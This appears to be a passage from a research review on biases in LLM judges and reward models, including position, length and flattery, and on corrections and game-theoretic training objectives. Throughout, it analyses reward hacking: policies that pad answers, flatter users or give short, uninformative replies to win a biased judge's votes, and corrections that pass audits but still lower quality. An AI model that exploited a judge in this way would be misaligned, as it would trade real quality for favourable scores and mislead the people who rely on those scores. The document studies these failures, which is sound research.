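The direction of the bias also varies across other measurements. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, the judges chose the first slot in both orders for 15.0% of comparisons and the second for 4.2%. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), model judges agreed with people 63.0% of the time when the answer people preferred came first and 69.3% when it came second. *BayesJudge* allows for this variation by estimating a separate slot effect for each judge. In simulated data, it estimated 0.01 for a neutral judge and 1.40 for a biased one. On the paper's scale,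 1.40 means the first of two equally good answers wins about 94% of non-tied votes. The method also detected order effects in real judges' comparisons of summaries.

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports another large effect. It tested RRM-7B, a model trained to compare answers, on pairs where one answer followed the user's instructions better. Reversing the order of every pair changed the model's accuracy by 46.2 percentage points, from 29.6% to 75.8%. With the orders mixed at random, its accuracy was 51.0%. Averaging over both orders would remove this judge's position bias but leave its accuracy little better than chance.

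Xu, Liu and colleagues trained their own judge on shuffled pairs, and it changed by only 1.3 points on average across six tests, compared with 22.1 for RRM-7B. Shuffling probably helped, though the two judges also differ in other ways. When they trained policies by DPO, they also discarded pairs on which the judge's choice changed with the order. This removes contradictory votes but also most of the close comparisons.

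There is little evidence on position bias in human raters. *PerSo* (2026), a test of social reasoning, recorded how often people and models chose each of two options. Twelve of the 15 models chose the first option between 45% and 58% of the time, and three clearly favoured the second. The human results can't be compared with the models' because the correct answer was in the second slot in most of the cases people saw. Research on summarisation has found that human assessors sometimes score identical summaries differently, but this inconsistency doesn't show that they prefer one slot. A proper test would show the same pairs in opposite orders to randomly chosen groups of raters.

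### Why near-ties matter in self-play

Slot effects decide more votes when the answers are close in quality. With a slot effect of 2, an answer that leads by 4 in log-odds wins in both orders 88% of the time, while one that leads by 0.4 does so only 15% of the time.

The slot effect itself may also grow as the answers become harder to tell apart. In *AudioJudge* (2025), older models that judge speech showed more position bias as the gap between two clips' human quality ratings narrowed. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of text judges in which the quality gap strongly affected position bias but the difference in length did not.

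The similarity of two summaries is a poor guide to whether a judge's choice between them will change with their order. In the experiment with *Guardian* articles, pairs on which the choice changed had an average similarity of 0.876, compared with 0.868 for the others, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. However, nearly all the summaries were close paraphrases, so the experiment couldn't compare similar pairs with very different ones. The proposed explanation is that judges rely on position when they have to choose and see little difference in quality.

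Self-play produces many pairs of similar answers because both answers come from the same policy, and they become more alike as training concentrates on a few successful kinds of answer. Position bias may therefore decide a growing share of the votes late in training. A developer who tested the judge on answers from two different models would underestimate the problem.

Letting the judge declare a tie did not reliably reduce position bias by itself. In the *Guardian* experiment, a tie option made overall verdicts less consistent in six of eight settings, often because a judge called a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other. When judges first wrote an analysis of the summaries on each criterion and could then declare a tie, disagreement between the orders was 44–65% lower than when they judged each criterion without either step. But only 9–29% of comparisons then had a consistent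 winner, so most would provide no preference to train on.

### Forcing ties between answers with the same meaning

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S-SPPO*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, build the tie into training. They found that PairRM, the judge in the SPPO experiments, often gives one of two answers an extreme chance of winning even when both mean nearly the same thing. They use a separate language model to measure the similarity S of the answers, from 0 to 1, and replace the judge's win rate P with

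1/2 + (1 − S) · (P − 1/2).

If the judge gives an answer a 95% chance of beating a rival, and the two answers have a similarity of 0.9, the corrected chance is 54.5%. At a similarity of 1, it is 50%. A second change to training pushes the model's internal representations of the winning and losing answers apart, so that the model can still distinguish them even when near-ties are frequent.

The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for Llama-3-8B. They are higher than the earlier SPPO results because they come from a different version of the benchmark's judge.

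| Training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 35.7% | 42.2% | 44.8% |
| With forced ties | 38.4% | 43.9% | 46.2% |
| With separated representations | 37.0% | 43.8% | 45.2% |
| With both | 38.2% | 44.8% | 47.5% |

On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, SPPO's score fell from 31.0 to 29.8 over the three rounds, while the corrected method's rose from 30.0 to 31.5. These gains are modest, and using forced ties alone produced only 1.4 points of the final AlpacaEval gain. The fully corrected model also wrote longer answers, averaging 2,287 characters to SPPO's 2,128. Its raw win rate was 5.4 points higher than SPPO's, but its length-controlled win rate was only 2.7 points higher.

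A padded answer often means almost the same as the plain one, so the correction shrinks padding's lead, but it never reverses it. With a similarity of 0.9, a 60% win rate becomes 51%, and padding remains the best response. The correction can also shrink the lead of an answer that deserves to win, since adding or removing a "not" can make an answer wrong while barely changing its measured similarity. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this risk for advanced mathematics and code, though accuracy on school mathematics problems did not fall.

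Forced ties do not replace averaging the two orders. Chen and colleagues prove that their correction keeps the game constant-sum, but the proof assumes that the judge's two win rates already add up to 1. If they add up to 1.75, as in the first example, a similarity of 0.9 reduces the total to about 1.07. Only a similarity of exactly 1 removes the excess. Chen and colleagues' experiments did not measure slot effects, so the gains show the value of damping overconfident verdicts in general.

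### When a player can exploit position

Fixed slots can mislead a developer even though the player can't change the position bonus by writing differently. If the developer always shows the new model's answer first, an answer that is worse by 0.4 in log-odds still wins 83% of the time in the example, so the developer would mistake a decline for progress.

Position bias can affect strategy if the judge rewards different qualities in the two slots. Suppose it favors a long answer in the first slot but, having already read one answer, favors a short one in the second. If these preferences are equally strong and the order is random, they cancel, and length makes no difference. If the slots are fixed, the first player should pad and the second should be brief. The equilibrium then requires a different policy for each slot, and a single policy in self-play can't fill both roles unless its input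 identifies its slot.

Randomising the order doesn't cancel position bias when one kind of answer gains more from a favoured position than another. Suppose a long answer gains 2 in log-odds from coming first and a short one gains only 1. Averaged over both orders, the long answer wins 57% of the time. On this pair, the judge behaves like one with a position effect of 1.5 and a length bias of 0.5, so padding is a best response if it otherwise lowers the answer's log-odds of winning by less than 0.5.

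Slot effects vary with content. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which older models chose between descriptions written by a person and by a model, in both orders. Order decided 72% of Llama 3.1 70B's choices when the model-written description was its own, compared with 26% when another model had written it. Llama chose its own descriptions 63% of the time overall, but 83% of the time when order did not decide. Averaging over the two orders kept its measured preference for its own text above 50% but made it look much weaker than its preference for other models' text. A method that reinforces answers by win rate would have trained on that false difference. There is no comparable evidence of an interaction with length.

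Bias towards positions inside the user's question is different, because the policy can respond to it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on questions that list several possible answers. Every model's accuracy depended on where the correct option was in the list, and some significantly favoured the first option over the last. A policy can't rearrange the list, but it can choose which option to endorse. When it can't determine the answer, picking the first option may be a best response to a judge that favours that position. Shuffling the options before they reach the policy wouldn't remove this strategy, because the policy could still pick whichever came first. To remove it, the judge would have to score the same answer under several orders of the list.

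## What happens when one bias is removed from the judge?

Averaging verdicts over both orders of the answers removes a judge's basic preference for one position, but padding and flattery have no such simple remedy. Developers can instead keep the same judge and correct the payoff by subtracting the estimated effect of one feature from the verdict. Whether the answers improve depends on which strategy works best once that feature no longer helps.

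### Charging for length

The simplest correction charges each answer an amount α per unit of length. If |y| is the length of answer y, the log-odds that y beats y′ become

log-odds before the charge − α·(|y| − |y′|).

Swapping the answers reverses the sign of the penalty, so the two players' chances of winning still add up to 1 and the theory of the game still applies. In the earlier model, where l units of padding gain b·l and lose c·l²/2, the best amount of padding falls from b/c to (b − α)/c. With b = 0.5 and c = 0.1, a penalty of 0.25 cuts padding from 5 units to 2.5, and a penalty of 0.5 eliminates it. (These figures and those in the other worked examples below are invented.) A larger penalty gives players a reason to cut useful material too.

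Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, built this charge into DPO. DPO treats r̂(y) = τ·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as the answer's reward. With the charge, the loss for a vote in which y_w beat y_l is

−log σ(r̂(y_w) − r̂(y_l) + α·(|y_w| − |y_l|)).

The policy learns less from a comparison when the winner was longer, because length already explains part of the vote, and more when the winner was shorter. The best policy is then proportional to π_ref(y) · exp((r(y) − α|y|)/τ), which is the usual reward-maximising policy with the length penalty α|y| subtracted from the reward.

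"Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization" tests DPO with an added length penalty on a model with 2.8 billion parameters, using human votes on dialogue and summaries. Winning answers in the data were only about 5% longer than losing ones in dialogue and 8% longer in summaries, yet ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long as those in the data. With the length penalty, answers stayed close to their length before DPO. A strong KL penalty also kept answers short, but at the same average length, models with the length penalty and a weaker KL penalty had win rates nearly 20% higher in dialogue and nearly 15% higher in summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge.

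The length bias behind this growth was hard to see in the training data, where the reward r̂ had little or no correlation with answer length. On the trained policies' own answers, length explained 30–46% of the variance in r̂, even in models trained with the length penalty. Park and colleagues also warn that their method needs an explicit formula for the feature it penalizes and may not prevent exploits other than verbosity.

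### A bias parameter for each annotator

A developer has to choose α, but the votes themselves contain some information about bias. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, give each annotator k a parameter θ_k for how much that person favours a declared feature. If δ(y) is 1 for answers with the feature and 0 for the rest, the loss is

−log σ(r̂(y_w) − r̂(y_l) + θ_k·(δ(y_w) − δ(y_l))).

This has the same form as the length penalty, except that training estimates θ_k along with the policy. Compared with ordinary DPO, a vote changes the policy less if it agrees with the annotator's bias and more if it goes against that bias. Votes between two answers that both have the feature, or both lack it, have the same effect as in ordinary DPO.

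The votes can't determine how biased the annotators are as a group. Suppose three annotators favour padded answers by 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4 in log-odds. Padding may be worthless, in which case those numbers are their biases. Or padding may deserve a reward of 0.8, in which case their biases are 0.4, 0 and −0.4. Both explanations predict the same votes. Ferrara and colleagues prove that, in general, when enough annotators have judged the same comparisons, the votes determine the differences between their biases but not the average.

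The average strongly affects the policy, because moving an amount a from the annotators' biases into the reward multiplies the policy's odds of using the feature by exp(a/τ), which is about 3,000 for a = 0.8 and τ = 0.1. Developers therefore have to choose an anchor, which can be the feature's frequency in the reference policy or a target such as equal use of two groups of names.

The reference anchor cancels the feature's effect on quality as well as the bias toward it. The earlier exploit had a bias of 0.8 in its favour and a quality loss of 0.4, and the votes reflect only the net lead of 0.4. If the reference uses the exploit in 10% of answers, ordinary DPO at τ = 0.05 would raise that to 99.7% at its optimum, while the reference anchor would keep it at 10%. An unbiased judge that still noticed the loss of quality would make the exploit almost disappear.

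In one experiment, Ferrara and colleagues introduced the biases themselves. They ended each answer with a signature whose first name suggested a gender and a race, and had 60 simulated annotators vote with an average bias of about 1.0 toward each favoured group. DPO raised the policy's probability of using a name that suggested the favoured group from 0.5 to 0.96. The correction removed 81–95% of that increase, which would leave a probability of about 0.52 to 0.59.

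With 30,847 votes from 227 real annotators, the correction removed about half of the lengthening that DPO caused. It ignored length differences unless one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, which may partly explain the weaker result. In both experiments, the corrected models moved no further from the reference model than DPO did, and their judged quality did not fall.

When the researchers declared only one of the two features in the signatures, the policy kept its preference for the other feature. The correction removed only part of the preference for the declared feature.

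### Removing a direction inside the reward model

*One Bias After Another*, from March 2026, corrects a reward model from the inside, in a procedure called mechanistic reward shaping. Just before it produces a score, a reward model represents the answer as a long list of numbers, h. To find the part of h that tracks length, the researchers collected concise and verbose correct answers to the same mathematics questions. They subtracted the average h of the concise answers from that of the verbose ones and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p. The corrected reward model computes its score from

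h − (p·h)·p,

which contains nothing along p. If the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, the procedure works like a length charge in which the model's own internal signal replaces the word count. The corrected model still scores each answer alone, so the unpenalised equilibrium is still its highest-scoring answer. Padding stops being a best response only if its whole advantage lay along p. Anything else that lay along p, including useful detail, also stops earning reward.

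The experiments compared five reward models on correct and incorrect answers. The verbose correct answers averaged 477 words and the concise ones 171. An older model favoured verbose answers, as expected. Several newer ones had the opposite bias and sometimes chose a concise wrong answer over a verbose right one, apparently because their developers had curated the training data to discourage verbosity. Removing p narrowed the gap in both cases without lowering accuracy on the concise answers.

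The same procedure worked for expressions of doubt. Before the correction, opening a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. Afterward, the models preferred direct answers on questions where they ranked the plain answers correctly, and doubtful answers on questions where they ranked the plain answers wrongly. Sycophancy and a preference for particular models' writing styles were harder to correct this way, perhaps because no single direction captures them.

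### When another exploit takes over

A player who can no longer gain from padding may turn to something else. Suppose an answer contains l units of padding and h units of another exploit, such as flattery. Each unit of padding gains 0.5 and each unit of flattery 0.4, and they share one quality cost because both use up the reader's patience. The net effect on the score is

0.5·l + 0.4·h − 0.1·(l + h)²/2.

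The best response is five units of padding and no flattery. At that point, the marginal penalty for either exploit is 0.5, and flattery gains only 0.4 per unit. If a correction cancels the gain from padding, the best response becomes four units of flattery and no padding.

With separate costs, 0.1·l²/2 and 0.1·h²/2, the player uses five units of padding and four of flattery from the start. Cancelling the gain from padding removes the padding and leaves flattery at four. Substitution therefore requires some interaction between the exploits. Costs that overlap partly give a result in between:

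| Costs | Before the correction | After the correction | Quality loss before | Quality loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 5 padding, 4 flattery | 4 flattery | 2.05 | 0.80 |
| Half shared | 4 padding, 2 flattery | 4 flattery | 1.40 | 0.80 |
| Fully shared | 5 padding | 4 flattery | 1.25 | 0.80 |

(Half shared means that the cost is 0.1·(l² + h² + l·h)/2.)

With fully shared costs, the player switches suddenly from padding to flattery. Reducing padding's gain from 0.5 to 0.45 only cuts padding to 4.5 units, but once the gain falls below 0.4, the player drops padding and uses four units of flattery.

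Substitution can improve answers. In the last row, the quality loss falls from 1.25 to 0.80, and an unbiased judge would prefer the new answer to the padded one 61% of the time. The correction does harm if the judge overlooks more of the damage from the new exploit than from the old one. If the judge notices only half the damage from flattery, the true quality loss rises to 1.60, and an unbiased judge would prefer the padded answer 59% of the time.

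### Six outcomes of a correction

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) classifies corrections by comparing the policies that training would produce with and without each correction. The classification depends on whether true quality changes and whether the average level of any exploit other than the corrected one changes.

| True quality | Other exploits unchanged | Another exploit changes |
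|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

In the example with fully shared costs, the switch to flattery is a contaminated success if the judge notices all the damage, and harmful substitution if it notices only half. A further category covers corrections whose outcome depends on the answers used to estimate the bias. For instance, a length correction might succeed if it is estimated from human votes but fail if it is estimated from a language model's votes.

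Developers usually test a corrected judge on an audit set, a fixed collection of answers such as RewardBench. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from an audit set can always distinguish success, contaminated success, harmful substitution and overcorrection, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in the set.

The proof gives each answer three numbers: its length, its level of a second exploit, and its quality. The judge's score is their sum, and the correction removes length from the sum. In the starting model's answers, each number follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Under a KL penalty, the correction then lowers the average of each other number by its correlation with length, divided by τ. Four starting models give four outcomes:

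| Correlation of length with the second exploit | Correlation of length with quality | Change in the second exploit | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5/τ | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5/τ | +0.5/τ | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | Slightly positive | −0.5/τ | Slightly negative | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5/τ | Overcorrection |

The four rows differ only in the starting model. They use the same judge, correction and audit set, so their audit scores are identical.

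In the row for harmful substitution, the second exploit becomes less common. The taxonomy counts a change in either direction as substitution, which is a loose use of the word. The proof also works if substitution requires an increase. Changing the correlation from 0.5 to −0.5 makes the second exploit more common, and the rest of the argument still holds. A negative correlation also fits the shared-cost example, since answers with more of one exploit then tend to have less of the other.

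The theorem shows that audit sets can fail but not how often they do, so they can still be useful. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Xueru Wen and colleagues (2025), in which reward models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results under best-of-n selection and 0.61 with results after reinforcement learning. The proof also requires an audit set that differs from the starting model's own answers. A developer who audits the starting model's answers and knows τ can reweight them to estimate the effect of training, though the estimate is poor if training favours answers that the starting model rarely gives.

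According to a companion theorem, developers can tell the outcomes apart by measuring quality and every listed exploit in the two trained policies. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it gives developers a list of what to measure.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

To see whether substitution happens in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against a recent Skywork reward model. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens and did four runs each with λ = 0, 4 and 8. They then tested the models on MMLU, which uses multiple-choice questions, and on TriviaQA, where a model has to produce the answer itself and state how confident it is.

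| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

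The penalty shortened answers as intended, and accuracy on MMLU held steady. But at λ = 8, accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 15 percentage points while confidence rose by four. Confidence also became less predictive of which answers were right. None of this happened in training without the penalty, so the penalty is the likely cause. The models' tendency to give in to a user's objection did not change significantly.

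Lamparth and colleagues classify the result at λ = 8 as harmful substitution. They argue that reward models use confidence as a sign of quality, and that a length penalty discourages hedging because hedges add length. That fits the earlier evidence on judges that give lower scores to answers expressing doubt. But stated confidence barely changed, so most of the growth in overconfidence came from the fall in accuracy. The experiment is strong evidence that the penalty did harm, but weaker evidence that training pushed the model toward confidence instead of length. Lamparth and colleagues did not check whether the trained policy's judge gave higher rewards to more confident answers, or whether the penalty led the model to decline more questions.

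The size of the penalty also matters. Without it, training lengthened answers by only 12 tokens. At λ = 4, average length was roughly what it had been before training, and the changes in accuracy and confidence were at or near the limit of statistical significance. At λ = 8, answers were 22 tokens shorter than before training, so the clearest harm came from a penalty that more than reversed the growth. Accuracy at λ = 8 is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 29% to 52% from four runs. Testing more closely spaced penalties, including values below 4, would show whether a correction matched to the judge's bias does any harm.

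### Corrections that pass their own tests

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published length corrections. One, by Zeyu Huang and colleagues (2025), fits a curve of reward against length across many prompts and subtracts it from the reward. The other, from *One Bias After Another*, removes a length direction, a method Fein and Lamparth helped develop. Lamparth and colleagues used the original and corrected versions of each of five reward models to pick the best of several answers.

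By its own measure, the calibration method worked very well, reducing the average size of the correlation between length and reward, pooled across prompts, from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n selection and the pairwise game both compare answers to the same prompt, and the correlation within prompts did not follow the same pattern. The table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates for the answers picked after each correction against those picked before it, so 50% means no change.

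| Reward model | Correlation within prompts, original | After calibration | After removing the direction | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | +0.17 | +0.05 | +0.01 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI Llama-8B | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.01 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama-8B | +0.13 | −0.07 | +0.09 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen-8B | +0.07 | −0.14 | +0.03 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
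| Skywork Qwen-0.6B | +0.09 | −0.23 | +0.04 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

After calibration, all four newer reward models favoured shorter answers to the same prompt, and three had a stronger length bias than before. For example, suppose reward rises by 0.2 per hundred words among answers to the same prompt but by 0.5 across prompts, partly because prompts that call for long answers are easier to answer well. Subtracting 0.5 per hundred words removes the overall trend but leaves a bias of −0.3 within each prompt. Players in a pairwise game would then have a reason to write too little.

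The changes in win rate were small, and even the correlation within prompts did not predict them well. The smallest Skywork model ended with the strongest bias against length but improved the most under calibration. Removing the length direction left the AllenAI model with almost no correlation, yet its answers became clearly worse. Calibration lowered the same model's accuracy on school mathematics from 71.5% to 67.9%. These results show that a correction can pass an audit and still fail. They don't show substitution, because Lamparth and colleagues did not measure other exploits in this experiment. The researchers also used the calibration method's default settings.

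More direct evidence links length and flattery. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit users who had described a personal conflict and whom other users had judged to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were on average 124.5 characters shorter than answers that didn't, after controlling for the model and the prompt. In a separate test where the models gave only a verdict of right or wrong, the verdict had no reliable relationship with length. The endorsing answers may have been shorter because criticism takes more words to explain.

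A length penalty would therefore favour endorsement. If it subtracted 0.2 in log-odds per 100 characters, endorsement would gain a lead of about 0.25. A critical answer that wins 55% of votes would then win 49%, so flattery would become the best response. The GRPO experiment found no such shift, but it measured whether models abandon correct answers under pressure, which is a different kind of flattery.

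Published papers rarely include the measurements needed to detect any of this. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on correcting biases in preference training. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence comes from the re-test above. Another 12 reported better results from the trained policy but did not track a stated list of other exploits. The remaining 13 did not measure the quality of the trained policy's answers. No paper measured the policy's confidence. The published evidence for the other 25 methods can't rule out substitution, but the survey doesn't show that those methods failed.

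### Correcting several biases at once

One response is to correct all the known biases together and test the result on the trained policy's own answers. In the shared-cost example, cancelling the gains from both padding and flattery leaves the player with no reason to use either. Ferrara and colleagues' method accepts several features, and their experiment with signatures shows why declaring all of them matters. Testing on the policy's own answers would have exposed the length bias that Park and colleagues could barely see in their training data.

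This reply is right about the known exploits, but there may be others. Suppose a third exploit gains 0.3 per unit and has the same cost. Once padding and flattery stop paying, the player uses three units of it. The quality loss has still fallen from 1.25 to 0.80 to 0.45, so each correction helped. Repeated correction works well if the remaining exploits are weak and the judge notices the harm they do, but it may not improve quality if the judge overlooks most of the harm from the next exploit. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend that developers claim only "no substitution within the measured panel".

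Some biases are also hard to correct. Removing a single direction did not correct flattery, and an agreement penalty like that of Shapira and colleagues needs a reliable way to recognise false beliefs. Correcting linked features together may remove useful information they share. It is also impossible to tell a shared bias from a deserved preference using votes alone, so someone must decide how common each additional feature should be.

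Testing many features produces false alarms. With 20 independent features and a 5% significance level, a harmless correction has a 64% chance of appearing to change at least one. Developers can reduce false alarms by repeating the test with a different starting model, which Lamparth and colleagues recommend anyway because the starting model can affect the outcome of a correction.

They also suggest applying only part of a correction and measuring quality at several strengths. If quality is higher with a partial correction than with none, the full correction was too strong. If every strength lowers quality, the correction is probably removing something useful. A weaker correction is not necessarily safer, however. In the shared-cost example, cancelling half the gain from padding already causes a complete switch to flattery.

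The hardest part of the test is measuring true quality. The harm from the length penalty was visible on TriviaQA because its questions have known answers. On such questions, developers can also use a calibration reward to protect confidence directly. For open-ended requests, they usually have to rely on another judge, and if that judge misses the same flaws as the first, they will mistake harmful substitution for success.

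## Would a different game resist exploits better?

Developers can also keep the same judge and change the policy's objective. A reward maximiser seeks the answer with the highest score, and self-play seeks a Nash equilibrium. In a third approach, a leader answers first, then a follower reads that answer and tries to write one that the judge will prefer. Economists call this a Stackelberg game.

### Three objectives under one biased judge

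If the judge's votes fit the Bradley-Terry model and a bonus for padding gives a padded answer the highest score, then reward maximisation, the unpenalised equilibrium and sequential play all lead to that answer. The reward maximiser gives it by definition. It is also the Condorcet winner, so it is the only unpenalised equilibrium. In sequential play, the leader picks the answer that does best against the follower's strongest reply. The padded answer wins at least half the time against any reply, while any other answer wins less than half the time against the padded one, so the leader pads and the follower does too.

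With a KL penalty, the exploit spreads further under reward maximisation than in equilibrium. In the earlier example with a 60% win rate and τ = 0.05, its share rose to 99.7% under reward maximisation and 45% in equilibrium. A larger τ for the reward maximiser would remove this difference. Sequential play also gives 45% for both leader and follower, because the exploit adds ten points to a player's win rate whatever the other player writes.

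Larger differences appear when no answer beats all the others. In the earlier invented cycle, padded beats concise 60% of the time, flattering beats padded 55%, and concise beats flattering 65%. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2026), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that which answer a reward model scores highest in a cycle depends on which pairs the raters compared. If they never compared concise with flattering, flattering gets the highest score, because the remaining votes favour flattering over padded and padded over concise.

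| Objective | Concise | Padded | Flattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, no votes on concise against flattering | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Reward, no votes on concise against padded | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward, no votes on padded against flattering | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Nash equilibrium | 17% | 50% | 33% |
| Stackelberg leader | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Follower's reply to that leader | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The leader pads because a padded answer wins 45% of comparisons with its strongest rival, while a concise answer wins 40% against its own strongest rival and a flattering one wins 35%. The equilibrium policy gives a padded or flattering answer 83% of the time. The reward maximiser avoids both exploits in only one of the three cases, where the data don't include the comparison that the concise answer would lose.

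Sequential play can select an answer that loses to every other answer. Suppose three padded answers form a cycle in which each beats the next 70% of the time, and each beats a plain answer 55% of the time. The equilibrium policy always pads, because the Smith set contains only padded answers. The leader gives the plain answer, because it wins 45% of the time against any padded answer, while each padded answer wins only 30% of the time against the one that beats it. But the follower then replies with padding. The leader's rule can also introduce an exploit. If three sound answers form the cycle and a flattering answer loses narrowly to each, the leader flatters.

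### The case for equilibrium methods, and its cost

Equilibrium methods should depend less on which answers the raters saw. Munos and colleagues show that a reward model's scores depend on the policy that generated the training answers, even with unlimited votes. A preference model with unlimited votes learns the correct probability for every pair in its data, however often each pair appears. Developers who train in several rounds could therefore keep their preference model and add new comparisons, instead of fitting a new reward model each time. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that a preference model also depends on the sample when data is limited.

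Their other argument is diversity, since the equilibrium serves each group of raters in a cycle some of the time. Mixing also limits how often any one exploit appears, but not how often exploits appear in total. Neither advantage removes a bias that raters share, because an accurate preference model reproduces that bias.

In Munos and colleagues' summarising experiment, plain self-play won 48.9% of comparisons with a reward-maximising model. Their preferred method, Nash-MD, trains against a blend of the current policy and the reference, and won 59.8% when the reference had a small weight. A policy trained only to beat the starting model beat it in 94.3% of comparisons, but beat the reward maximiser in only 14.8%. Munos and colleagues caution that the reward and equilibrium methods used different training judges, so the comparison doesn't establish which objective is better.

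A pairwise judge may also be harder to learn. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, compare two ways of learning from the same votes. There are K answers and n votes on each of the M = K(K − 1)/2 pairs. The true probabilities come from scores, with P(yᵢ ≻ yⱼ) = 1/2 + rᵢ − rⱼ. An unrestricted pairwise model estimates each probability only from the votes on that pair. A scalar reward model estimates each answer's score from all its comparisons. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error is at most

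- pairwise model: √(ln(2M/δ) / (2n))
- scalar reward model: √(2(K − 1) · ln(2K/δ) / (nK²))

The first bound is larger by a factor of order √K. With 100 answers, 100 votes per pair and δ = 0.05, the bounds are about 25 and 4 percentage points. Larger errors give a policy more to exploit, because training shifts the policy toward the answers that the judge overrates.

This is a toy analysis, and it favours the scalar model by assuming that scores exist. If the true preferences contain a cycle, a scalar model makes errors that no number of votes can fix. The bounds are also worst-case limits rather than measured errors, and a neural preference model learns about one pair from votes on others. Pooling votes does not correct a bias that all raters share. If they all give padding the same bonus, the scalar model only estimates that bonus more precisely.

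### A leader and a follower

In Stackelberg learning from human feedback, the leader's policy π sees only the prompt, and the follower's policy ω also sees the leader's answer. Without penalties, the objective is

max over π, min over ω, of the average of P(y ≻ y′ | x), with y drawn from π(· | x) and y′ from ω(· | x, y).

The order of moves changes the value of randomising. In simultaneous play, randomising protects a player because the opponent can't know which answer is coming. In sequential play, the follower sees the leader's actual answer, so the leader gains nothing by randomising, and the unpenalised game always has a solution in which neither player does. The follower's best reply to a given answer also stays the same when the leader's policy changes.

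Pásztor and colleagues see the follower as a way to improve answers after training. Suppose the preferences of three equally large groups of users form a cycle, and one user keeps asking until the model gives their favourite of three answers. Independent draws from the Nash equilibrium produce it within two attempts 56% of the time and within three attempts 70% of the time. If the leader picks the first answer at random and the follower responds to each previous answer, the figures are 67% and 100%, because the follower moves through the whole cycle.

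The same skill makes the follower a direct test of the judge's biases. Its task is to produce an answer the judge prefers to the one it is given, so if the judge favors padding, the "improved" answer will contain more of it.

The experiments are a rare comparison of the three objectives. Pásztor and colleagues trained five small reward models on human ratings of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each model cast one vote, and lower complexity and verbosity counted as better, so their combined vote could reward answers for being too short. A preference cycle appeared in 57% of the sets of 20 answers to the same prompt. The table shows how often each trained version of Qwen2.5-0.5B beat the original on each attribute.

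| Attribute | Reward maximisation | Nash-MD | Stackelberg leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 52% | 73% | 78% |
| Correctness | 39% | 63% | 67% |
| Helpfulness | 32% | 65% | 69% |
| Low complexity | 89% | 76% | 71% |
| Low verbosity | 85% | 86% | 83% |
| Average | 59% | 73% | 74% |

The reward maximiser had collapsed to one generic reply, a short and simple apology for being unable to discuss politics. On average, the judge preferred it to the original model's answers. The two games avoided this collapse, but the choice of equilibrium may not be the reason. The reward maximiser was trained on the average of the five scores, so a big lead in brevity could make up for unhelpfulness. The games counted votes, so brevity could never contribute more than one vote in five. Training a reward maximiser on votes against a fixed opponent would show whether counting votes is enough to prevent the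 collapse.

Sequential play could produce the same exploit. With the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B and equal weight on the two roles, the leader won 85% of comparisons with the original model, while leaders trained with other weights won 72–77%. The equal-weight leader exploited a weakness in the judge by answering every prompt with a short, uninformative request for more details. Pásztor and colleagues note that the method had optimised its objective effectively even though the answers were poor.

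The follower's advantage is also uncertain. With the smallest model, the leader tied with Nash-MD and the follower beat it 59% of the time, though a follower's answer takes two attempts. With models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the follower only tied with Nash-MD, and Nash-MD beat the leader more than 60% of the time. The judge used in training also scored these comparisons, so they measure success in the game rather than the quality of the answers.

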